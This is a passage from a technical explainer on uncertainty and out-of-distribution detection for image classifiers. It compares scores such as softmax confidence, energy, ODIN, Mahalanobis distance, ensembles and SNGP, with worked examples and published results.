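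- r(x), the conditional risk, is the probability that the classifier mislabels x if x is familiar.
- g(x) = p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) is the likelihood ratio.

The researchers then required each detector to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones.

| Score | AUROC | OSCR area | Selective risk at the required rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.157 |
| r + 0.2g | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.143 |
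| r | 0.76 | 0.86 | cannot meet them |
| r + μg, with μ tuned | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.133 |

The likelihood ratio has the best AUROC of the three fixed scores but the worst selective risk of those that meet the requirement. It doesn't measure how hard a familiar input is to label, so it accepts ambiguous inputs as readily as clear ones. The conditional risk has the best OSCR area but accepts too many unfamiliar inputs to meet the requirement.

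The OSCR column needs some care because the correct classification rate has two definitions. Franc and colleagues compute it over accepted ID inputs only, whereas Dhamija and colleagues divide by all ID inputs. Franc and colleagues object that OSCR ignores how many familiar inputs the system accepts. This objection applies to their own version but not to Dhamija and colleagues' original, which falls whenever the system refuses a familiar input it would have labelled correctly.

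The proposed evaluation is the last column of the table. The designer sets a minimum acceptance rate for familiar inputs and a maximum for unfamiliar ones. Each method is then either given a selective risk or marked as unable to meet the targets. Requiring the designer to set these targets seems reasonable, since anyone deploying the system has to choose them anyway.

The same conflict appeared in real networks. With handwritten digits as the familiar data and letters in unusual typefaces as the unfamiliar data, a detector called ViM had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.936 for the softmax score. But when both accepted 80% of digits, ViM let through about one misclassified digit in 500 and softmax about one in 7,000. Combining the two scores kept the high AUROC (0.987) and the low risk. With pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data, though, another single score had a higher AUROC than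 the combination.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, found something similar in networks that recognise human actions from video. They measured how well several scores detected misclassified clips, using the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (AURC, lower is better). Two scores popular for OOD detection, energy and the maximum logit, did worse than plain softmax on three of four datasets. Where the gap was largest, their AURC values were 66 and 64, compared with 46 for softmax. On the fourth dataset, all three scores performed nearly equally.

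### Combining the two scores

The best combination is the one with the lowest total penalty. As in Chow's rule, let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer and λ for refusing a familiar input. Let k be the extra penalty for answering an unfamiliar input instead of flagging it, and π the share of unfamiliar inputs in the stream.

Among inputs that look like x, familiar ones occur in proportion to (1 − π)p_ID(x) and unfamiliar ones in proportion to πp_OOD(x). Answering costs r(x) on average for each familiar one and k for each unfamiliar one. Refusing costs λ for each familiar one. Dividing through by (1 − π)p_ID(x), the system should answer whenever

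r(x) + k × π/(1 − π) × g(x) ≤ λ

With no unfamiliar inputs, π is zero and this is Chow's rule again.

With λ = 0.2, k = 1 and 1% unfamiliar inputs, g has a weight of 1/99. The animal at dusk has a conditional risk of 0.5, so the system refuses it however familiar it is. A clear photograph of a dog has a risk of 0.05, and the system accepts it unless the photograph is at least about 15 times as probable under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one. The airplane with a 95% probability of "dog" also appears to have a risk of 0.05, but the system refuses it because its likelihood ratio is far above 15. The system needs both the risk and the likelihood ratio to handle all three inputs correctly.

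Franc and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of r and g is also optimal when the designer limits the error rates instead of setting penalties. Xia and Bouganis named the task selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution (OOD) data in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). They reported that improving OOD detection often directly worsens performance on this combined task. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives two ways to estimate a combined score, one from familiar data alone and one that also uses a sample of unfamiliar data.

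That second sample matters because, without assumptions about the distributions, no learning method that sees only familiar data can guarantee a nearly optimal selector, however much data it gets. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove this in *SCOD*. The intuition is that the familiar sample looks the same whatever unfamiliar inputs arrive later, but the best selector depends on those inputs through g. Their method estimates g from unlabelled inputs recorded in deployment, which contain both kinds. A method that uses familiar data alone can work only if its assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs hold.

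*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a benchmark. The system accepts an input only if its OOD score and its confidence score each pass a separate threshold. Precision is the share of all accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled. Recall is Dhamija's CCR. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the new metric, DS-F1, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves.

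DS-F1 can settle comparisons in which the separate measures disagree. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, training with CutMix made a network better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar but worse at separating its own mistakes from its correct answers. Ordinary training gave the better DS-F1 score.

Adding a second score can never lower DS-F1, because one of the thresholds can always be set to accept everything. So only the size of the gain matters, and it was small for near-OOD images. For an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, the best second score raised DS-F1 from 67.4 to 67.7 on near-OOD images and from 57.0 to 59.2 on far-OOD images.

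The choice of thresholds mattered more than adding a second score. Li, Sha and colleagues tuned the thresholds on one unfamiliar collection, CIFAR-10, and then tested on handwritten digits. Using two scores together gave an F1 of 26.0, against 24.4 and 24.9 for the single scores. With thresholds tuned on the test data itself, the two scores would have reached 31.9. Adding the second score therefore raised F1 by between one and two points, while not knowing the unfamiliar inputs in advance lowered it by about six. F1 also depends on the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs in the test set, so values from test sets with different ratios aren't comparable.

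### Regret, the avoidable part of the error

A high conditional risk can be aleatoric, as with the animal at dusk, or epistemic. Regret measures only the epistemic part. It is the model's expected loss on an input minus that of the best possible predictor, which uses the true label probabilities.

If half of all viewers would call the animal a cat and half would call it a dog, the model and the best predictor are both wrong half the time, so the regret is zero. If 95% of viewers see a cat and the model answers "dog", the model's error rate is 95% and the best predictor's is 5%, so the regret is 0.90.

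Regret also depends on the loss measure. Paplhám and colleagues describe an image that has a 0.9 probability of being a cat, but the model assigns that label only 0.55. If the loss counts only wrong labels, the regret is zero, because "cat" is still the best answer. Under log loss, which penalises a low probability for the true label, the regret is 0.29.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, based a reject option on this quantity. The true label probabilities are unknown in practice, so their rule averages the regret over all the parameter values that remain plausible after training, and refuses when the average exceeds a fixed penalty. They prove that this rule minimises the expected total of regret and refusal penalties. They also show that the averaged regret equals the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters under log loss, and the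 variance of the predicted mean under squared error. Both are standard scores for epistemic uncertainty. They estimate regret, although researchers often test them on OOD detection.

### Three tasks with three different best scores

Paplhám and colleagues give the best score for each task, and the reasoning is similar for each. The likelihood ratio is best for separating the two distributions because flagging an input like x adds detections in proportion to p_OOD(x) and false alarms in proportion to p_ID(x). To avoid errors at a fixed coverage, the system should refuse the inputs with the highest expected loss, which is the total uncertainty, because every refusal reduces coverage by the same amount. To keep regret low, it should refuse the inputs with the highest regret.

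These scores can rank the same inputs differently. The likelihood ratio doesn't use labels, so an ambiguous image and a clear one can have the same ratio. Regret shrinks as the training set grows, while the ratio stays the same.

To show this, Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem on a line with three difficult regions. In one, the true curve oscillates too fast for the model to fit. In another, training data are sparse, and in the third, the data are noisy. They used each score to pick out 20% of the inputs. The likelihood ratio picked out the sparse region, total uncertainty picked out the noisy region, and regret picked out the places where the model's curve was wrong.

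A designer may want to limit both total error and regret while accepting as many inputs as possible. The best score is then

(1 − w) × aleatoric uncertainty + w × regret

where w is between 1/2 and 1. At w = 1/2 the two parts count equally and the score is equivalent to total uncertainty. At w = 1 it is regret alone.

### Ranking fourteen methods on each task

Measuring regret requires the true label probabilities, and a dataset with one label per image doesn't contain them. Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which many people labelled the same image, and treated the spread of their answers as the true probabilities. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. DCIC is a group of eight datasets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, and APPA-REAL contains guesses of people's ages from photographs of their faces.

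They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on each task and calculated the Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. One task was active learning, which means choosing which inputs people should label next. The table shows how closely each task's ranking agrees with the regret ranking under log loss, or under absolute error for age predictions.

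| Compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection, near / far | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Avoiding errors | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret again, with a new random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The last row suggests that random variation in training doesn't explain the disagreement, at least on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL. The medians exclude three DCIC datasets on which the regret ranking wasn't stable between seeds.

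The individual correlations are still imprecise. If we treat the fourteen methods as a sample, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.65. The agreement between regret and OOD detection on CIFAR-10H also depends on the loss, and was between 0.22 and 0.53 under two other losses. It is safer to conclude that success at OOD detection is weak evidence of success at estimating regret than that the two are unrelated. The regret ranking also covers only familiar images, because regret isn't defined for an image with no correct label, such as an airplane when the only labels are "cat" and "dog".

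The strong agreement between regret and avoiding errors seems to be a feature of these datasets. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the total risk, so ordering images by regret was almost the same as ordering them by total risk. When the researchers trained networks on the full spread of human answers, less of the remaining error was avoidable, and the two tasks could give different results. On one dataset of tree photographs, the agreement was 0.98 after training on single labels and 0.25 after training on the full spread.

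Even perfect knowledge of regret didn't help much in choosing images to label. On DCIC, selecting images by their true regret did no better than random choice in the median, and about 4% worse when training used one label per image. Selecting by true regret beat random choice on APPA-REAL, but standard scores such as entropy generally did better on both datasets. High regret means the model is wrong about an image, but active learning needs images whose labels will improve the model on many others.

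Paplhám and colleagues state several limits. The spread of human answers is only a proxy for the true probabilities. Their regret measure also includes error from a network that is too simple or badly trained, so it doesn't reflect only a lack of data. They used one network architecture per dataset and three to five random seeds.

### Which score suits which decision

The right score depends on what the system will do with an uncertain input.

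| Decision | Best score in theory | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm when inputs stop resembling the training data | Likelihood ratio g | Detection and acceptance rates, or J |
| Refuse familiar inputs that the model would get wrong | Total uncertainty | Selective risk at a stated coverage |
| Do both at once | Weighted sum of r and g | Selective risk at stated acceptance rates for both kinds of input |
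| Pass an input to a better-informed model or person | Regret | Average regret at a stated coverage |
| Choose which input to label next | Expected improvement after retraining | Accuracy of the retrained model |

The third row fits the doctor's case most closely, because a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whether the lesion was unfamiliar or just hard to classify. Regret is more useful to a hospital deciding which scans to send to a specialist. A scan that specialists would disagree about has high total uncertainty but little regret, so a second opinion is unlikely to settle it.

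Like the likelihood ratio, the conditional risk and the regret can't be computed exactly in a deployed system, because they require the true label probabilities. Designers have to estimate all of these scores from what a trained network produces.

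## How a network's outputs and features are turned into an uncertainty score

Most of a classifier's layers turn a photograph's pixels into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them, and the last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. A designer can compute an uncertainty score from the logits, from the features, or from the disagreement between several networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into methods that change how the network is trained and methods that don't. A hospital that buys a finished classifier can only use methods that leave the training unchanged.

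### Scores from the softmax probabilities

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses only the largest probability:

u(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

It requires no unfamiliar examples and no retraining, and the network computes the probabilities anyway. Entropy uses all of the probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes share it equally. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a baseline score of 0.4, but their entropies, using natural logarithms, are 0.67 and 0.95. With only two classes, entropy and the baseline always rank inputs in the same order. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score equivalent to entropy and found that its results closely tracked the baseline's.

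Neither score depends on the overall level of the logits, which is why the dog and the airplane in the earlier example both got 95%. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6) also produce identical scores, because each logit in the second set is 6 higher than the matching one in the first.

| Quantity | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (10, 7, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Entropy | 0.27 | 0.27 |
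| Largest logit | 4 | 10 |
| Energy | −4.07 | −10.07 |

### Maximum logit and energy

The simplest way to keep the overall level is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit, with a minus sign so that higher still means less certain:

u(x) = −max_k z_k

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) found that scoring inputs by their largest logit beat the softmax baseline, which uses the largest probability, on problems with hundreds of classes. One likely reason is that similar classes split the probability. If five dog breeds each have a logit of 10 and every other class is far lower, the largest probability is only about 0.2, but the largest logit is still 10.

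Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Energy is low when at least one logit is high. It separates the dog, which has an energy of −4.05, from the airplane, which has an energy of 6.95. Like the largest logit, energy takes almost no computation and needs neither retraining nor unfamiliar examples.

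The softmax confidence and the energy are linked by an exact formula:

log(max_k p_k) = E(x) + max_k z_k

For the logits (4, 1, 0), this gives −4.07 + 4 = −0.07, and e^−0.07 is about 0.94. Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a larger maximum logit, so adding the two terms cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Liu, Owens and colleagues show this with a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number, whose softmax confidences were 1.00 and 0.99 but whose energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

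In tests of a CIFAR-10 network on six unfamiliar datasets, switching from the softmax score to the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, which raises the joint probability J at the 95% threshold from 0.47 to 0.64. Average AUROC improved by only one percentage point, and it fell on the texture and house-number datasets.

The training loss doesn't guarantee lower energy for familiar images, so designers have to check this on their own network. Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that energy reflects how common an input is in the training distribution, because training raises the correct class's logit and so lowers the energy of training images. But the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing its loss.

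Energy and entropy also score ambiguous images differently. If the animal at dusk has logits of (4, 4), its energy is −4.69, which is lower than the −4.05 of a clear dog with logits of (4, 1). This makes energy suitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs but poor at flagging mistakes, which is consistent with its weak results on misclassified video clips.

### ODIN's temperature and input perturbation

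ODIN, the detector that missed half of the house numbers in the earlier example, starts from the softmax baseline and makes two adjustments. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. The first adjustment divides the logits by a temperature T, typically 1,000, before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

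At T = 1, a class whose logit is far below the largest contributes almost nothing to the sum, so it hardly matters whether it is 5 or 15 below. At a high temperature it does matter. The exponentials are then close to straight lines, and the largest probability is approximately

1 / (K − (1/T) Σ_j (z_max − z_j))

The score now depends on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Liang and colleagues found that this gap tends to be larger for familiar images. In one of their examples, an image of a dog had a "dog" logit close to its "cat" logit but far above its "truck" logit, while an unfamiliar image had one high logit and the rest were close to each other.

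Suppose the dog's logits are (10, 8, −5) and the unfamiliar image's are (4, 1.3, 1.3). Both have a top probability of 0.88 at T = 1. At T = 1,000, the dog's top probability is 0.3352 and the unfamiliar image's is 0.3339. The difference is tiny, but a threshold between the two values separates the images.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes ODIN's temperature as returning the softmax score to the scale of the logits, and says this insight led to the maximum-logit score. The two scores are only partly alike, because ODIN's still depends only on differences between logits. It therefore gives the logits (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6) the same score at any temperature T.

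ODIN's other adjustment changes the image itself. It moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_k p_k(T))

The gradient ∇_x measures how the log probability responds to each pixel. Shifting every pixel by a small ε in the direction that raises the log probability increases it by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum is usually larger for familiar images, even when a familiar and an unfamiliar image start with the same score, so the perturbation widens the gap between them. Computing the perturbed score takes one backward pass and a second forward pass.

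ODIN doesn't require retraining, but Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using unfamiliar images. They held out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection for tuning and tested on the rest. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gave a separate ε for each collection, which a designer can't do without knowing what unfamiliar inputs the network will receive. *Generalized ODIN* instead chooses ε without unfamiliar data. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

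Their headline result was a drop in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on cropped TinyImageNet pictures. In a harder test in the same paper, they trained the same type of network on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used images from the other 20 as unfamiliar inputs. FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%, so J at the 95% threshold rose from 0.15 to 0.18.

### Distances between features

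The last layer reduces several hundred features to one logit per class, which can remove signs that an image is unusual. Feature scores use the features before this reduction to detect those signs. Here, h denotes the features of a new image.

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from h to the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The designer runs the training images through the network, computes the average features μ_c of each class c, and estimates one covariance matrix S for the spread around those averages. The score is

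u(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

S⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score in the first feature and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, connects the Mahalanobis score to the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible detector. If each class's features follow a normal distribution with covariance S, and unfamiliar features are spread evenly, then the ratio is high where familiar features are rare. The two scores rank images similarly but not identically, although Ray presents the rankings as equivalent. Suppose all classes are equally common, and one image is equally far from two class averages, while another is that same distance from one average. Both images are far from all other averages. They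 get the same Mahalanobis score, but familiar features are about twice as dense around the first image, so its likelihood ratio is about half as high.

Nearest-neighbour scores drop the assumption about the shape of each class. They keep the features of all the training images and use the distance from h to the k-th closest one:

u(x) = distance from h to its k-th nearest training feature

A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image, but it also raises the scores of rare classes. With 100 dogs and one cat in the training set, k = 5 gives even an ordinary cat a high score, because four of its five nearest neighbours are dogs. The designer also has to store the training images' features and search them for every new image. Ray's CIFAR-10 network has 45,000 training images with 512 features each, so the designer would store about 23 million numbers. The Mahalanobis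 score needs only the class averages and one matrix.

ViM, which stands for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. The features of training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions. ViM finds those directions and computes the residual r, the part of h that lies outside them. It then treats the length of the residual as the logit of an extra class, "none of the above":

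v = α‖r‖

u(x) = exp(v) / (exp(v) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

The designer sets α so that the average v over the training images equals the average of their largest logits. For an image with logits (4, 1, 0), a v of 2 gives an uncertainty u of 0.11, and a v of 6 gives 0.87. Ranking images by u gives the same order as ranking them by v + E(x), so ViM amounts to energy plus a penalty for features that point in unusual directions.

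These feature scores require no retraining or unfamiliar examples, but they all need the training data or statistics computed from it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that privacy rules may prevent this. Their alternative needs only the last layer's weights. It finds the main directions of the weight matrix, scales h to length 1, and measures how much of h lies along those directions. A low value marks the image as unfamiliar.

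### Feature collapse and the CenterLoss study

A feature score can fail when the network discards information about its input. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may keep only what helps with that task, such as ear shape and coat pattern. A picture of an airplane may then end up with the same features as a picture of a cat. No score computed from those features, or from the logits that depend on them, can tell the two pictures apart. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) calls this loss of input information "feature collapse".

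In a related effect called neural collapse, the features of familiar images shrink towards their class average late in training. This could help distance scores, because anything outside a tight cluster should be easier to detect. But the network may also have discarded the variation that would have distinguished an unfamiliar image from familiar ones.

Ray tested this with CenterLoss, an extra training penalty equal to the average squared distance between each image's features and the centre of its class. The detector, called GOEN, takes features from an early and a late layer, scales them to length 1, and computes the Mahalanobis score. A small second network then combines that score with two other measures, one of which is entropy. Ray trained this second network on familiar images, 5,000 images of house numbers, and 2,000 images of random noise.

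| Version of GOEN | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average AUROC | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 93.4% | 0.9366 | 0.8955 |
| Without CenterLoss | 93.1% | 0.9483 | 0.9079 |

CenterLoss made the classes more compact and accuracy slightly higher, but detection was worse, with average AUROC lower by 0.0117. The evidence for this drop is thin because the comparison uses only one training run for each version. Over five runs with CenterLoss, average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. If it varies as much without CenterLoss, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, which is as large as the drop itself.

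The detector's training also included house numbers and noise, which make up two of the three test collections, although Ray kept the test images separate. So the third collection, 50 classes from CIFAR-100, gives the best evidence. On that collection, the version without CenterLoss reached 0.9079, while the five runs with it averaged 0.8930 with a standard deviation of 0.0039. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, but there was only one run without CenterLoss.

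The explanation is also open. Ray suggests that CenterLoss narrows the space between classes, where unfamiliar images might fall. But the penalty only pulls images towards their own class centre, not the centres towards each other. Ray also suggests that very compact classes make the covariance matrix hard to invert reliably, which would affect the Mahalanobis score in particular. Lost information is a third possibility, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the three.

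### Disagreement between several models

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. Training brings their predictions together on the training images, but their predictions can differ on other inputs. Ray's ensemble had five members, and its uncertainty score was the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on after training, runs each image through the network many times, and treats each run as a separate member of the ensemble. Ray used 20 runs with half the units switched off, but applied dropout only to the input to the last layer, so all 20 runs used the same underlying features. If an airplane and a cat have the same features, the runs can't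 be used to distinguish them.

The standard way to measure disagreement is mutual information. Suppose there are M members, and member m gives class k the probability p_mk. Let p̄_k be the average over the members. Now pick a member at random and draw a label from its probabilities. Mutual information measures how much the choice of member reveals about the label:

I = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log(p_mk / p̄_k)

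The logarithm of the ratio splits into log p_mk and −log p̄_k. The terms with log p_mk add up to minus the average entropy of the members. In the terms with log p̄_k, averaging p_mk over the members gives p̄_k, so they add up to −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k, the entropy of the average prediction. Therefore

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

In words, mutual information is the total entropy minus the average entropy. Two ensembles with two members each show why the subtraction matters.

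| Members' predictions | Average prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The average prediction alone doesn't distinguish these cases. In the top row, each member gives high probability to a different answer, which suggests that the training data didn't settle the question, so the uncertainty is epistemic. In the bottom row, both members spread their probability across the answers, as they should for an ambiguous image like the animal at dusk, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. The measure that separates the two cases is the same mutual information that equals the averaged regret under log loss.

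Mutual information is also zero when both members predict (0.99, 0.01), because they agree. This holds even if the image shows an airplane and the 0.99 is the probability they assign to "dog". The method therefore works only to the extent that the members make different mistakes on unfamiliar images.

Neither approach needs unfamiliar examples, but both take a lot of computation. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much training as a single network. Dropout avoids the extra training, but the designer must include it in the network from the start. Both approaches also slow down prediction. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a single network took 3.9 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs took 27.1, and a ten-member ensemble took 38.1.

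### SNGP: making one network aware of distance

In an ordinary classifier, confidence depends on how far an image's features are from the boundary between the classes. An image of an airplane can get a confident label because it is far from that boundary, even if it is also far from every training image. Liu, Lin and colleagues designed SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, to make the uncertainty of a single network depend on distance from the training data. It changes the last layer and constrains the earlier layers.

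The new last layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows as an input moves away from the training examples. It measures the similarity between two sets of features h and h′ as

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

The similarity is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. For a new image, let k be the list of its similarities to all the training images. The variance is

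1 − kᵀVk

where V is a fixed matrix computed from the training data. If the image is far from all the training images, every similarity is close to 0 and the variance is close to 1. Computing this exactly is too slow for large training sets, so SNGP uses an approximation based on 1,024 random functions of the features. To make a prediction, it draws logits from a normal distribution with the computed variance and averages the resulting softmax probabilities. A high variance moves the average towards an even split.

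A Gaussian process can't identify an airplane as unfamiliar if earlier layers have given it the features of a cat. SNGP prevents this in networks built from residual blocks, which output x + g(x), their input plus a learned correction. During training, it rescales the weights in g, a step called spectral normalisation, so that the distance between the corrections for two inputs is at most α times the distance between the inputs, where α is below 1. The corrections can then cancel only part of the difference between the inputs, so no block maps different inputs to the same point. After n blocks, the distance between two images is at least (1 − α)ⁿ and at most (1 + α)ⁿ times the original distance.

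That guarantee rules out a complete collapse of distances but permits something close to it. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the network could still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it by a factor of 58.

SNGP requires training the network with both changes, but it needs no unfamiliar examples. A prediction took 6.3 milliseconds in the tests above. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a CIFAR-10 network, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images, and reported the area under the precision–recall curve.

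| Method | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.887 |
| Ten-member ensemble | 0.888 |
| SNGP | 0.905 |

They also trained a chatbot to recognise requests for 150 services and tested how well it could detect requests for anything else. AUROC was 0.897 for the ordinary network and 0.969 for SNGP. Both results used the Dempster–Shafer metric, K/(K + Σ_k exp(z_k)), which ranks inputs in the same order as energy. Part of SNGP's advantage may therefore come from keeping the overall level of the logits.

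Later evidence on limiting the earlier layers is mixed. Charpentier and colleagues added such limits to two other single-network methods. This reduced feature collapse and could improve detection on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or tissue slides. It also lowered accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. For example, a network that had to keep information about colour did worse on digits in new colours. They also trained the network so that the original image could be reconstructed from its features, but this did not prevent collapse.

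### Training on examples of unfamiliar images

Outlier exposure takes a more direct route and shows the network unfamiliar images during training. The designer collects images that belong to none of the classes. For a familiar image with label y, the loss is the usual −log p_y. For an outlier, it is

−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

This is smallest when every class has the same probability, so, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* puts it, the method forces a uniform softmax distribution on the outliers. The full training loss is

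average loss on familiar images + λ × average loss on outliers

where λ sets the weight of the outliers. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives an airplane 95% for "dog", the outlier loss is 1.52. At 50/50 it is 0.69, the minimum. After training, the designer can use the ordinary softmax baseline as the score, at no extra cost per image.

Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed a version that acts on energy instead. It penalises familiar images whose energy is above a limit m_in and outliers whose energy is below a higher limit m_out:

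max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

With limits of −10 and −4, for example, an image with an energy of −7 adds a penalty of 9 whether it is familiar or an outlier. The penalty is zero once all familiar images are below −10 and all outliers are above −4.

Both methods worked far better than scores from an unchanged network. On the same six unfamiliar collections as before, outlier exposure lowered the softmax score's average FPR95 from 51% to 8.5%, and the energy version lowered the energy score's from 33% to 3.3%. At the 95% threshold, J is 0.87 for outlier exposure and 0.92 for the energy version.

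How well results from training on outliers carry over to deployment depends on the outliers used. Liu, Owens and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection scraped from the web, after removing pictures that also appear in CIFAR. A collection that broad probably contains scenes and textures much like those in the tests. A hospital may have no comparable stock of scans that its classifier should reject. Training on outliers can also reduce accuracy on familiar classes shown in altered styles.

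### The same scores in tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests found smaller differences between the scores than the papers that introduced them did. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The 2026 column comes from Ray and the others from Wang and colleagues. Dashes mark scores that a study didn't include.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers (2025) | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers (2026) | ImageNet vs nature photographs (2025) | ImageNet vs textures (2025) |
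|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 95.6 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| Maximum logit | 97.7 | – | 93.0 | 88.4 |
| Energy | 97.9 | 83.8 | 94.2 | 88.9 |
| ODIN | – | 84.7 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | 95.8 | 60.7 | 43.3 | 70.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 85.9 |
| ViM | 99.0 | – | 84.6 | 92.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | 87.5 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | – | 87.7 | – | – |

Energy has a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline in three of the four columns, by at most four points, and a lower one in the fourth. ViM has the highest AUROC on textures but is well behind on nature photographs. The score based on last-layer weights that Wang and colleagues proposed did well on both, with 95.4% on nature photographs and 95.7% on textures, though they were testing their own method.

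The Mahalanobis score varies most. On nature photographs its AUROC was below 50%, so unfamiliar images usually had smaller distances than familiar ones. On house numbers it reached 95.8% in one study and 60.7% in the other, although both used the same formula and the same two sets of images. Differences in the networks' features are the most likely reason, so a good published result for this score is weak evidence of how well it will work on another network.

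The small lead of the ensemble and dropout in the 2026 column is hard to interpret. The softmax, energy, ODIN, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores in that column all came from Ray's single network, which had probably trained badly. It labelled only 87.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for dropout and 95.3% for the ensemble, and averaging five networks rarely adds eight points of accuracy.

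## Why distance from the training data does not guarantee uncertainty

Many standard classifier networks become more confident as an input moves away from all their training data, although intuitively they should become less certain. In almost every direction, their confidence approaches 100%. Models that estimate the probability of images have a similar flaw, often assigning higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

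### Why confidence grows in almost every direction

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn a number t into max(0, t). Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes t through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the whole network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are

z = Vx + a

Here x is the list of input values, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. Switching a unit on or off changes V and a, so the network divides the input space into regions, each with its own V and a. There are finitely many regions, because N units have at most 2^N on-off patterns. Each region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

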